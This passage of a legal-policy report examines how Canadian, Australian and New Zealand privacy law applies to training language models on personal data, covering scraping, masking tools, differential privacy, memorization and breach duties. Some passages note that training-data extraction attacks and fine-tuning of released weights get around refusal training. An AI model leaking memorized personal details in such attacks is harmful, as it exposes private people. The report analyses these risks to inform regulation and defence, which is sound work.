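
OpenAI had more trouble with section 9.1 of Quebec's statute, which since 22 September 2023 has required technological products and services offered to the public with privacy settings to use the most protective ones by default. ChatGPT's setting for sharing conversations, "Improve the model for everyone", was on by default. OpenAI argued that users made a positive choice when they clicked "Continue" during sign-up, and that the section concerned only disclosure to outsiders. The regulator replied that users who click "Continue" are choosing to use the service, not agreeing to a less private setting, and recommended that OpenAI turn the setting off by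 default. OpenAI's listed commitments do not include that change either.

### Australia: fair collection and sensitive information

A developer covered by Australia's Privacy Act must comply with Australian Privacy Principle 3 when it copies personal information into its dataset, even from a public page. The information must be reasonably necessary for the developer's functions or activities, and the developer must collect it by lawful and fair means. It must also collect the information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable, which a company scraping millions of pages could probably show.

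Fairness is harder to establish. The OAIC warns in its guidance for AI developers that people often don't know their information is being scraped, and that such covert collection may be unfair, depending on the circumstances. The bicycle seller intended the public to see the number, which helps the developer. Someone whose address appears in another person's angry post has a much stronger case that the collection was unfair.

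The rule for sensitive information is stricter. It requires consent, and its exceptions do not include training a model. If a member of the bicycle forum writes about giving up cycling because of epilepsy, a developer needs that member's consent to collect the post. The developer could argue that publishing the information implied consent, but a message meant for other cyclists is poor evidence that the member agreed to its use in training a commercial model. Any general crawl will contain many such messages, so a developer that keeps them is probably breaching APP 3. The federal Canadian approach would be hard to apply in Australia, because consent is still required when the developer reduces the risk.

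An organization that already holds people's information faces a different test. Suppose an Australian company has run the forum since 2014 and now wants to train a model on its archive. Under APP 6, it needs members' consent unless an exception applies. The main exception applies if members would reasonably expect the new use and it is related to the reason the company collected the information, or directly related if the information is sensitive.

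The OAIC advises developers to pay particular attention to what people expected when their information was collected. If a company that runs a bicycle forum wanted to train a language model on members' posts from 2014, what those members learned about chatbots after 2022 would therefore not help its case much. The company would also have to explain how training the model relates to running the forum.

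### New Zealand: an exception for public information

New Zealand's Act is more permissive about public pages. IPP 2 normally requires an agency to collect personal information from the person concerned, but not if it reasonably believes that the information is publicly available. The Act defines publicly available information as information in a printed or electronic publication that is generally available to the public, free or for a fee. An open forum seems to qualify. New Zealand's exception, unlike the Canadian ones, does not depend on who provided the information, so its wording covers both the seller's advertisement and the accusation about stolen bicycles.

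IPP 3A, the new duty to notify people whose information an agency gets from someone else, has exceptions that may allow scraping without notice. The agency must normally take reasonable steps to tell them, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it has the information, why it collected it, who will receive it, and how to see and correct it. One exception, here as well, covers publicly available information. Another applies where notice is not reasonably practicable, and notice would seldom be practicable for a company holding billions of pages.

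IPP 3A also does not apply to information that an agency collected before 1 May 2026, so existing archives are excluded. It seems more likely to affect a developer that buys customer records or obtains posts from a members-only support group, because that information is not public and the supplier may know how to reach the people concerned.

Two other principles have no similar exception for public information. IPP 4 requires the means of collection to be lawful, fair and not unreasonably intrusive in the circumstances, with particular attention to children. A developer that, like OpenAI, made no effort to exclude children's sites would struggle to meet this requirement. IPP 1 allows an agency to collect only the information necessary for its purpose, so it could support the Canadian regulators' objection to overbroad collection.

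A model doesn't need this seller's number to learn how people write phone numbers, because a placeholder or an invented number would teach the same pattern. Even if a crawler can't know what is on a page before copying it, it could remove phone numbers as it saves each page. A tribunal would have to decide whether IPP 1 requires this, and there seems to be no New Zealand decision on the point.

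## Do safeguards during training prevent memorization, and do they satisfy the law?

Developers can make models memorize much less personal information, but none of the common safeguards prevents memorization entirely. Differential privacy, the one method with a mathematical guarantee, makes models noticeably worse, and its protection weakens quickly for details that appear in several places in the training data. The laws of all three countries require reasonable protection, not perfect protection. Removing duplicates and masking identifiers are now inexpensive enough that a developer would struggle to justify skipping them, while the drawbacks of differential privacy are probably still too great for a large general-purpose model.

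### Removing duplicates

Models are much more likely to memorize repeated text than text they see once, so developers usually remove duplicates before training. This has little downside and can improve the model. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance fell significantly when repeated text made up more than 3% of the training data.

The deduplication software compares pages. If three mirror sites carry the bicycle seller's advertisement, it can keep one copy and discard the other two. But if the seller's number is in the signature of 200 different posts, all 200 copies of the number stay in the training data, because no two posts are identical.

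Developers may also add duplicate documents back into the training data. Google drew more heavily on some sources than others when training VaultGemma because the sources differed in quality, so a single document could appear up to seven times (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025).

Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive data with more text and putting it early in training, because models can forget what they stop seeing. A developer could roughly follow the second recommendation by training on forums first and encyclopedias last. Putting individual phone numbers early would require finding them all, and the developer could then simply mask them.

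### Masking identifiers

Masking software turns "call Sam on 555 0142" into "call [PERSON] on [PHONE]". Older tools look for fixed patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings. Newer ones are language models that also use the surrounding words, which helps them tell a phone number from an order number.

OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts that it had used a tool of this kind throughout the training of its current models. According to the company, the tool masks private people's names and contact details but can leave a public figure's business address in place. OpenAI tested it on a public benchmark of artificial texts with the personal details already labelled. After fine-tuning on a small part of the benchmark, the tool found 98–99% of the labelled details, with a false-positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI also ran it on 80,000 synthetic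 chat excerpts that professional annotators had labelled, and reported that the tool's results largely matched their labels. The regulators had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on the company's own results.

Outsiders can now test a tool that is probably closely related to this one. On 22 April 2026, two weeks before the regulators published their findings, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a masking model that anyone can download and use commercially. The announcement does not mention the Canadian investigation, but it says OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally. In the model card, the technical document released with the model, OpenAI (2026) reports 98% recall and 94–97% precision on the same benchmark. Precision is the share of masked items that were actually personal details, so the remaining 3–6% matches the false-positive figure that the regulators received. The published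 model reached these figures without training on the benchmark, unlike the version described in the findings.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the published model, without fine-tuning, on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The table gives four of the English-language or mixed results.

| Type of text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial text with many identifiers | 85% | 86% |
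| Customer support | 84% | 46% |
| Medical questions | 82% | 32% |
| Financial documents | 49% | 64% |

Part of the gap between these results and OpenAI's comes from the scoring. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the tool marked exactly the right characters, while OpenAI's main figures count individual tokens. The type of text clearly matters too, since the tool was much better at finding e-mail addresses and phone numbers than names and postal addresses, whose form varies more between cultures.

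Uppala also found that the tool missed almost every name in Persian and Ukrainian text. That test used a general name-recognition benchmark, which probably included many public figures whom the tool is supposed to leave alone. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic text, recall was 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian, so the tool's performance in these scripts remains uncertain.

Recall also depends on what the annotators chose to label. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel two standard test sets according to detailed written definitions. In one set, 59–86% of the items in five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, were labelled only in the original version. Many were strings of characters in sentences that gave no hint of what they were. A tool that ignored them would have lower recall on the original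 labels than on the new ones.

### What the missed details add up to

If a training set contained one billion identifiers, a masking tool with 98% recall would leave 20 million of them unmasked, and one with 85% recall would leave 150 million. With 94–97% precision, the first tool would also mask roughly 30 to 60 million items that were not identifiers.

The harm from those 20 million depends on how they are distributed. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so if the tool misses the seller's number in the signature of one post, it will probably miss it in the same signature on 99 others, which could leave enough copies for a large model to memorize. If the tool instead had an independent 2% chance of missing the number each time, about two of the 100 copies would remain, and a large model would be unlikely to memorize it.

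OpenAI's stress tests suggest which people this would affect. The published model found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my mobile number is" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came afterwards and 32% when there was no such phrase. In a test with digits spelled out as words, recall was 67% across all types of identifier. A seller who writes a phone number in words to avoid spam is therefore more likely to have it end up in a training set.

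Even perfect masking may leave a person identifiable. For example, a local newspaper's comment section might contain the sentence "[PERSON], who runs the only bike shop in town, gave up driving after a seizure." Anyone who lives there knows whom it describes, and everyone else may be able to find the name on the shop's website. The court had to resolve the same problem in *Gordon*, the Canadian case about adverse drug reactions.

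OpenAI told the regulators that when its tool leaves an opinion or characteristic in the text, the tool can still remove the identifiers that link that information to someone. This works for many sentences, because a remark about an unnamed person's seizure usually doesn't identify anyone, but it fails when the remaining details point to one person. The published model often keeps such details by design, and OpenAI warns users that it does not guarantee anonymity.

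### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of data can affect the result of training, so the developer does not have to identify the sensitive parts. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit of data, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

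Here *D* is the training data with the seller's post and *D′* is the same data without it. The inequality means that including the post can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

To achieve this, developers change how training adjusts the weights. At each step, the software calculates the adjustment that each passage would cause, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, adds them together and then adds random noise. Each passage can therefore change the weights only slightly, and the noise obscures that change.

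Google trained VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, on 13 trillion tokens with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, a number that had a one in 100 million chance of appearing in a reply if the seller's post was left out of training would have a chance of at most about 7.4 in 100 million if the post was included. The guarantee also means that no membership inference test with a false-positive rate of 1% could correctly identify more than about 7.4% of the individual passages in the training data.

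This protection applies to one unit of data, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the seller's number appears in *k* sequences, the multiplier can rise to e^(*k*ε). For ε = 2, it is about 55 with two sequences, 22,000 with five and 485 million with ten. Multiplying a one in 100 million chance by 485 million gives more than 1, so with ten sequences the guarantee no longer limits that chance. Exact duplicates count as separate units, including the copies that the team created by sampling some documents several times.

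Making the person the unit would solve this, but the developer would have to know which passages concern the same person, which is impractical for a web crawl. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own transcripts could do it, because it knows which patient each transcript belongs to.

The guarantee describes the worst case, and real models may reveal much less. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for verbatim memorization on about a million passages from its training data and detected none, even when they accepted near matches. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. More targeted attacks have since extracted a little from VaultGemma, though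 less than from comparable models.

The safeguard greatly reduces quality. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of similar size and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, and found it about as good as ordinary models five years older than it.

| Test (share correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
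| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Differentially private models also make more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, asked it to write articles on the same subjects, and checked its claims against the originals. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had no visible benefit.

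This matters legally because developers also have a duty of accuracy. A developer could lower the risk that its model reveals a true detail about someone while raising the risk that it invents a false one. The study tested articles about science and AI, so the size of this effect for statements about private people is unknown.

### A penalty for memorizing records

Organizations that fine-tune models on sensitive records may have a better option. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose splitting the records in half and training a reference model on one half. They then train the main model on the other half, penalizing it whenever it gives a correct token a much higher probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn how symptoms point to a diagnosis, so learning this adds little penalty. But only the main model has trained on Jane Smith's file, so it is penalized if it gives her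 particular diagnosis a much higher probability.

In tests on student essays and clinical cases, this reduced memorization almost to the level of a model that had not been fine-tuned, with little loss of performance. Differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The penalty adds at most about a third to the computation of the main training run, but the reference model must also be trained, and the main model learns from only half the records. Repetition weakens this method too, because if Jane's file appears in both halves, both models can memorize it and the penalty will not apply. A clinic should therefore split its records by patient. The method also lacks the formal guarantee of differential privacy.

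### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training uses sample conversations and human ratings during fine-tuning to make a model more likely to decline certain requests. It affects what the model tells users more than what it has stored. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it trains its models to refuse to give private or sensitive information about people, even if a search engine would show it, and to avoid repeating training data. It also promised to test within six months whether its models could refuse requests for the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives.

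Training a model to refuse probably stops many casual requests, but determined users can get around it, as the extraction attacks on ChatGPT and Claude showed. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also fine-tune it to stop refusing.

Refusal training may not help in a case like Fernando's, where the customer wanted a pharmacy's phone number, because nothing in that request would prompt a refusal. The model would have to recognize that the number it was about to give belonged to a private person, which is much harder than recognizing a request for a stranger's address.

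### What counts as reasonable

New Zealand's IPP 5 requires an agency to protect the information it holds with safeguards that are reasonable in the circumstances. Australia's APP 11 requires reasonable steps to protect information from misuse, loss and unauthorized access or disclosure. Principle 4.7 of Canada's PIPEDA requires safeguards "appropriate to the sensitivity of the information", which vary with its amount, distribution and format. None of these rules specifies a training technique. If they cover memorized information, a developer's compliance depends on which measures were available, what they cost and how much harm a leak could do.

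The OpenAI findings offer only indirect guidance on Principle 4.7, because the regulators did not examine whether the company had complied with it. They considered masking mainly when deciding whether OpenAI had used more personal information than it needed, and the federal office also relied on masking in accepting implied consent. But their reasoning suggests that a flexible standard becomes stricter as techniques improve. The federal office accepted OpenAI's measures expecting the company to keep improving them and develop new ones.

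Masking tools are improving quickly. In October 2026, Hsu and Berlin reported that their masking model, about a tenth the size of OpenAI's, had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons with larger tools, even under the original labels. So a developer can't assume that a tool that satisfied a regulator in May will still be adequate in two years.

The standard is also vague. The regulators set no minimum recall and did not require an independent test. OpenAI will send them quarterly reports on its listed commitments, but those do not include the tool's error rate.

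Because the tool is free and runs on a laptop, even a small organization, such as a clinic that fine-tuned a model on unmasked helpline transcripts, would now find it hard to argue that masking was too expensive. Running the tool with its default settings might not be enough. OpenAI recommends human review and testing on an organization's own text in sensitive fields such as medicine. On a set of medical and legal questions, fine-tuning the tool on 10% of the training examples raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96%. A regulator could fairly expect an organization to do this modest amount of work for such a large improvement.

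### The problem of hindsight

The regulators used OpenAI's later tool to fault the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which left them open to the objection of hindsight. OpenAI had argued that the state of the art offered no less intrusive method, and the model card strengthens that argument. OpenAI built Privacy Filter from a model resembling its gpt-oss models, released in 2025, and used a model from the GPT-5 family to label some of the training data. Neither existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the internal tool has the same origins, OpenAI could not have built it in time.

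Judging by hindsight also discourages companies from developing better safeguards and telling the regulator about them, because doing so supplies evidence against their own earlier conduct.

The finding is easier to defend given what OpenAI knew and the tools it had at the time. By 2021, researchers had extracted names and phone numbers from OpenAI's GPT-2, so the risk was foreseeable. OpenAI was already using a third-party tool to filter identifiers out of users' conversations, but it did not mask them in the scraped text. The tool missed many identifiers, and processing trillions of words would have cost more, but simple pattern matching could have removed many e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

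The timing matters less for the security duties, which last as long as an organization holds the information. A tribunal could judge a training run by the techniques available at the time, and the decision to keep offering the model by those available now. A company that still runs a model from 2022 cannot go back and mask the training data, but it can filter the outputs, restrict access or retire the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

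## When a model repeats personal information, is that a disclosure or a security breach?

If a chatbot gives an ordinary user someone's private phone number, the company running it has disclosed the number, even though nobody there meant to. If an attacker tricks the model into producing the number, the company has more likely suffered a security breach. The label affects what the company has to show, because disclosing information generally requires consent or another permitted ground, however careful the engineering, whereas the security principles require only reasonable protection. Some leaks are both, especially when a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' records and the model repeats them to other customers.

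### A private number in an ordinary answer

Like Fernando, a software developer in Israel received customer service calls meant for a business. Novak says they began after Gemini gave out his number. The callers had asked a chatbot how to reach a company and were not attacking anything.

OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy statutes do not apply to outputs that users generate for personal or domestic purposes, which would exempt most conversations in which ChatGPT repeats personal information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the three provincial regulators replied that the exemption protects individuals who handle information for purely personal reasons, not organizations engaged in commerce. On their reading, the statutes still apply to OpenAI when someone asks ChatGPT for a plumber's number for personal use.

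The regulators treated ChatGPT's answers as disclosures by OpenAI. They found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to disclose personal information through GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 if the information was sensitive or the person would not reasonably have expected OpenAI to disclose it. In their view, people who are not public figures do not expect any such disclosure. Public figures may not either, depending on the details, even if the information is already online.

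OpenAI said that, in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 was 98% effective and GPT-4 100% effective at keeping private or sensitive information out of answers. It gave the regulators no evidence to corroborate these figures. Even if they are accurate, a 2% failure rate means 20,000 leaks in every million requests for private details, and a perfect score on, say, 300 test requests could not rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

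The evaluation also covered only what OpenAI had chosen to block, such as home addresses and other identifiers. The company had no metrics for whether its models would repeat opinions or rumours about people. The forum reply accusing the bicycle seller of dealing in stolen bicycles could therefore have appeared in an answer without counting as a failure.

OpenAI also argued in its defence that private people seldom appear in ChatGPT's answers because they seldom appear in the training data, and that a web search would usually reveal more about them. The first point is consistent with the extraction research for details that were online only once or twice. The regulators declined to comment on the second because they saw ChatGPT as fundamentally different from a search engine, though they accepted that the difference may have narrowed since.

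OpenAI probably could not have obtained the consent that the regulators required, because it does not know in advance whose details an answer will contain. For private individuals, the finding works more like a ban on disclosure, and a developer can come close to complying only by keeping their details out of the model or its answers.

The federal office accepted that approach and considered the disclosure complaint conditionally resolved, because OpenAI's masking tool and other safeguards may significantly reduce the private information in future outputs. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators considered it unresolved because their consent rules apply to disclosure as well as collection. Quebec's regulator found a breach of the law because OpenAI could not document that anyone had validly consented.

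In New Zealand, an agency may disclose information under IPP 11 only if it believes, on reasonable grounds, that a listed exception applies. One exception covers information from a publicly available publication, if disclosing it would not be unfair or unreasonable in the circumstances. The bicycle seller published the number, but giving it out as a shop's number seems unfair. A developer would also struggle to show that it believed an exception applied to a number it did not know its model could produce.

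A developer could not avoid Australia's APP 6 by arguing that nobody chose to reveal the personal information, because the OAIC's guidance on the key concepts of the Privacy Act counts an accidental release as a disclosure.

Both principles apply only to information that the organization holds. OpenAI holds the seller's post in its raw crawl, whether or not its weights contain it. A firm that runs a chatbot on a downloaded model doesn't have the crawl, so its responsibility depends on whether the weights contain the number.

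### Extraction by an attacker

Under the OAIC's guidance on key concepts, an organization does not disclose information when an outsider deliberately gets past its security, but it may still have breached APP 11 if that security was inadequate. New Zealand's IPP 5 and PIPEDA's principle 4.7 lead to a similar result.

In its guidance, the OAIC tells AI developers to assess the risk of "attacks designed to make a model regurgitate its training dataset", which it groups with data breaches. But the guidance does not cover APP 11, so it doesn't explain which defences against such attacks would be reasonable.

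The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner also treats leaks from models as a security matter. It gives the example of programming assistants that suggested real passwords and API keys (credentials that let one program use another) from their training data. A leaked password can do more damage than a leaked phone number because it may let whoever receives it open a database of thousands of other people's records.

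A developer could argue that a model that repeats personal information is disclosing it, and that there is no security breach because the user's access was authorized. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023, for example, typed an unusual request into a service that was open to the public.

Twelve regulators, including those of all three countries, endorsed the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), which says that mass scraping of personal information can be a reportable data breach in many jurisdictions, even where anyone can view the pages. It also tells websites to notify the people affected and the regulators where the law requires it. By analogy, permission to ask a chatbot questions should not authorize someone to extract its training data.

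This is only an analogy, because neither that statement nor its successor, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), deals with extracting personal information from a model. The 2024 statement, which sixteen regulators endorsed, covers AI training, but mainly to remind companies that privacy law applies when they train models on scraped data or on data from their own platforms.

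The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had collected its web data unlawfully, so under the scraping statements, a forum that failed to keep OpenAI's crawler out may itself have had a breach to consider reporting. It seems unlikely that any regulator expects this of a hobby forum, although the 2024 statement applies the duty to protect against unlawful scraping to small organizations too.

The defences that the regulators recommend to websites also suit a chatbot. They include limiting how many requests an account can make, watching for automated behaviour and blocking suspicious addresses. A company that logs its traffic could notice the roughly 3,000 near-identical requests needed to extract the bicycle seller's number. The regulators concede that sophisticated low-volume scraping can look like ordinary use, and so can an attack that needs only one well-chosen prompt.

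The attacker has duties too. A data broker that extracts phone numbers from a model is collecting personal information and needs a lawful basis. The domestic exemptions would usually cover someone who did this at home, though New Zealand's does not apply if the use would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. The attacker's breach does not excuse the developer, and the regulator would assess the developer's safeguards separately.

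### One customer's details in another customer's answer

The closest real case is from South Korea, where a start-up called Scatter Lab ran apps that analysed people's private messages on the messaging service KakaoTalk and gave dating advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users to develop a chatbot, Iruda, without deleting or encrypting names, mobile numbers or addresses. As Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times*, the chatbot then gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers.

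South Korea's privacy regulator found eight violations by Scatter Lab, the developer of the chatbot Iruda, and imposed fines and penalties of 103.3 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Users also brought a class action, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 Seoul judgment that is under appeal.

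Iruda selected its replies from about 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The leaked bank details could therefore have come straight from those messages, and probably did not come from memorized text. A fine-tuned model works differently, but customers are in much the same position, since the company has reused their private messages and shown parts of them to strangers.

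Suppose a phone company in Wellington fine-tunes a support chatbot on its customer chats, and the chatbot tells one customer where another lives. Three duties apply to the company:

- **Use.** The company collected the chats to solve customers' problems. Under IPP 10, it may train on them only if that purpose is directly related or another exception applies. APP 6 and PIPEDA's principles on consent and use raise the same question in Australia and Canada.
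- **Disclosure.** Nobody could reasonably believe that one customer was entitled to another's address, so no exception in IPP 11 would help, however carefully the company tested the chatbot. APP 6 and PIPEDA would not permit the disclosure either.
- **Security.** The company could have masked the addresses before training. If that was a reasonable step, it also breached IPP 5, and its counterparts would have breached APP 11 or principle 4.7.

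The company cannot pass these duties to the AI provider that did the technical work. Under New Zealand's Act, information that a provider holds only on a client's behalf counts as the client's, and the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner says agencies remain responsible when they use a third party's AI tool. PIPEDA similarly makes an organization responsible for information it transfers to someone else for processing. In Australia, the company and the provider may both hold the records, and if so, both must protect them.

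The provider takes on its own duties if it uses the records for its own purposes, such as improving a model that it sells to everyone. The New Zealand Commissioner warns that information shared this way may later leak, and suggests using tools that run offline or contracts that forbid the provider to train on the information. When OpenAI described its training on users' chats as internal use, Quebec's regulator answered that such training could, in some cases, disclose information to other users.

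A harder problem is that neither party may know enough to judge the risk, since the provider knows how its models are trained and the phone company knows what its customers wrote. The OAIC sensibly suggests that developers who leave privacy risks to their clients should give them the information or access they need to assess those risks. The OpenAI findings add nothing to this suggestion because the regulators excluded business customers' use of OpenAI's models from their investigation.

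### When a company must report a leak

All three laws require organizations to tell the regulator and the people affected about serious breaches.

| | New Zealand | Australia | PIPEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unauthorized or accidental access, disclosure or loss, among other things | Unauthorized access or disclosure, or a loss likely to lead to either | Loss, or unauthorized access or disclosure, because safeguards failed or did not exist |
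| Threshold | It is reasonable to believe that the breach has caused serious harm or is likely to | A reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to anyone affected is likely | It is reasonable to believe that there is a real risk of significant harm |
| Timing | As soon as practicable | Assess a suspected breach, normally within 30 days, then notify as soon as practicable | As soon as feasible |
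| If the company cannot contact people directly | Public notice | A statement on its website, which it must publicize | Indirect notice, such as an advertisement |

New Zealand's definition of a privacy breach expressly includes accidental disclosure, so even a leak to an ordinary user could be reportable there. Most such leaks will not be, because a breach is reportable only if it has caused serious harm or is likely to. Eight unwanted calls about a pharmacy are a nuisance, but disclosing the home address of someone hiding from a violent former partner would easily meet that threshold, and disclosing a working password might.

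The harm from an extraction attack depends partly on who obtains the information. Academic researchers who report a flaw privately and publish no one's details are unlikely to cause serious harm, which may explain why their attacks on commercial chatbots have not led to notifications. There appears to be no public record of any company in the three countries reporting the extraction of memorized personal information. PIPEDA requires organizations to record every breach of their safeguards, including those too minor to report, so a Canadian regulator could ask a developer what it had recorded.

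In the nearest reported case, which did not involve memorization, ChatGPT showed some paying users' names, e-mail and billing addresses, and partial card details to other users for nine hours in March 2023. South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than US$3,000, for failing to meet the duty to report, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The regulator thought it difficult to call the company's protective measures negligent. New Zealand's and Australia's duties to notify do not depend on fault either. PIPEDA's definition of a breach does require that safeguards failed or were missing, but a model that gives an attacker private details despite its training to refuse would probably meet it.

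In the March 2023 case, OpenAI could use its account records to work out whose details were exposed. After an extraction attack, a developer may have only a log of thousands of replies, some containing real details and others invented ones. It could search its training data for each phone number, but trillions of words contain so many strings of digits that an invented number might match one by chance. Even a true match might have no name beside it, or a name that hundreds of people share.

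None of the three thresholds requires the company to know who was affected. They depend on whether someone is likely to suffer serious harm or, in Canada, faces a real risk of significant harm, and a company could conclude this from a log full of home addresses before identifying anyone. In Australia, reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough to require an assessment, so a credible report from researchers could start the 30-day limit for completing it. Canadian regulations allow a company to give the regulator an approximate number of affected people if it does not know the exact number.

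The people affected would gain less. A notice that an unknown number of phone numbers from the public web may have leaked gives the bicycle seller no reason to think it concerns them, and they could do nothing useful except change a number that may be safe. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can give much more useful notice, because it has a customer list and could write to everyone whose chats it used.

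If a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, an attacker can extract personal details on a private computer, and the developer will have no log of it. It is also hard to call this unauthorized access when the developer invited the public to download the file. It is more natural to conclude that the developer disclosed the recoverable details when it published the weights. The release would then be the event to assess and, if the details were harmful enough, to report.

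## Can a person get access to their information in a training set or a model?

A developer that keeps its training text can search it for a person's phone number or e-mail address and show them the results. Searching for a common name is much harder, because the developer must avoid disclosing another person's details. Nobody yet has a way to list everything that a model's weights contain about someone. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law on access. The federal regulator has since accepted that a person with a common name may be told only that the name appears somewhere in the training data.

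### What each law promises

People usually need to see the information held about them before they can complain about its accuracy or use. The three laws describe the right of access in similar terms but differ on when an organization can refuse a request.

| | New Zealand, IPP 6 | Australia, APP 12 | PIPEDA, principle 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can get | Confirmation of whether an agency holds information about them, and access to it | Access to the information an organization holds | An account of the information's existence, use and disclosure, and access to it |
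| Time to respond | 20 working days | A reasonable period | 30 days, with limited extensions |
| If it involves someone else | The agency may refuse if access would be an unwarranted disclosure of that person's affairs | The organization may refuse if access would unreasonably affect that person's privacy | The organization must generally remove or withhold that person's information |
| If it is hard to find | The agency may answer that the information is not readily retrievable, or that it cannot find it despite reasonable efforts | No specific exception | No specific exception |

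The laws also have exceptions for matters such as threats to safety, but these seldom apply to training data. The last row matters most. New Zealand's Act takes account of how an agency holds information, so a developer with billions of unsorted pages could plausibly answer that one person's details are not readily retrievable. Awkwardly, this means an agency may owe people less if it never organizes its files. In Australia, the same developer would instead have to argue that it does not hold information about a "reasonably identifiable" person.

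In Canada, Parliament considered the cost of access when it passed PIPEDA. The national standard reproduced in Schedule 1 has a note suggesting an exception for information that is "prohibitively costly to provide", but section 2 of the Act excludes that note. Section 9 lists the exceptions instead, and cost is not among them.

### What regulators ask of AI developers

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has given developers little help on access. It described APP 12 (access) and APP 13 (correction) as relevant to generative AI but left both outside the scope of its October 2024 guidance. It acknowledged that people may struggle to find out when an AI system uses their information.

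The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner warns that training data, a model and its outputs may all contain personal information while offering "no practical way to access or correct it". Agencies must still develop procedures for answering requests and check who is asking, since AI tools make it easier to impersonate someone. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Commissioner's office, says these tools may not always be compatible with access rights, but that agencies using them on customers' information should have a procedure for access requests.

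The Commissioner suggests that, before adopting a tool, agencies consider whether they could give people their information on request. This is sensible advice for a clinic choosing a chatbot, because the clinic can keep patients' records out of the tool if the answer is no. It does not help the bicycle seller, whose post a developer has already scraped.

Canada's December 2023 principles on generative AI cover access to information collected while people use a system and to information in the model itself, particularly if it may appear in outputs. They do not explain how a developer could provide access to a model's contents. Under the principles, organizations should also keep information long enough for people to request it, especially after a decision about them. A developer has to reconcile this with its duty not to keep information longer than necessary.

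### What OpenAI gave its users

ChatGPT users can request a copy of their account data with the Export Data tool. OpenAI e-mails them a link to a compressed folder containing their conversations, e-mail address and details such as when each chat began. The link expires after 24 hours. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts accepted that a good self-service tool might satisfy most people, but found several faults with Export Data.

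The export files had names such as "model_comparisons.json" and were in a format that most people would struggle to open or read. The investigators could not understand some of the contents, so they could not tell whether the export was complete. It did not list the third parties that might have received a user's information, or disclose whether OpenAI had withheld anything. When users e-mailed a request, OpenAI directed them to the export tool, and its support team reviewed a case individually only if the user came back dissatisfied. The e-mail that delivered the export did not explain how to challenge it.

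All four regulators found that this breached the right of access. OpenAI promised to provide a more readable format and explain how users can challenge an export within six months of the findings, by early November 2026. Any online service could have these faults, and fixing them requires no advance in AI.

### Requests about the training data

OpenAI told the regulators that it gives people access to personal information in its training datasets only if it can verify that the information relates directly and uniquely to them. It gave an e-mail address and a phone number as examples of identifiers that would establish this. It said that it could run limited searches for other specific, verifiable identifiers, but named none. If someone has a common name and no such identifier, OpenAI confirms only whether the name appears in the data.

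One reason the company gave was that, without an index, each search needs custom engineering and a lot of computing power. Another was that a search can expose other people, because the words after a name may concern a namesake or have nothing to do with either person.

The regulators accepted that these difficulties were real but found that OpenAI was not doing enough. It had gathered vast amounts of personal information, often without people's knowledge and without strong measures to limit what it collected, so the size and disorder of the collection were a weak excuse. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large scraped dataset, likewise doubts that regulators would accept a developer's inability to find someone's data as a reason for not deleting it.

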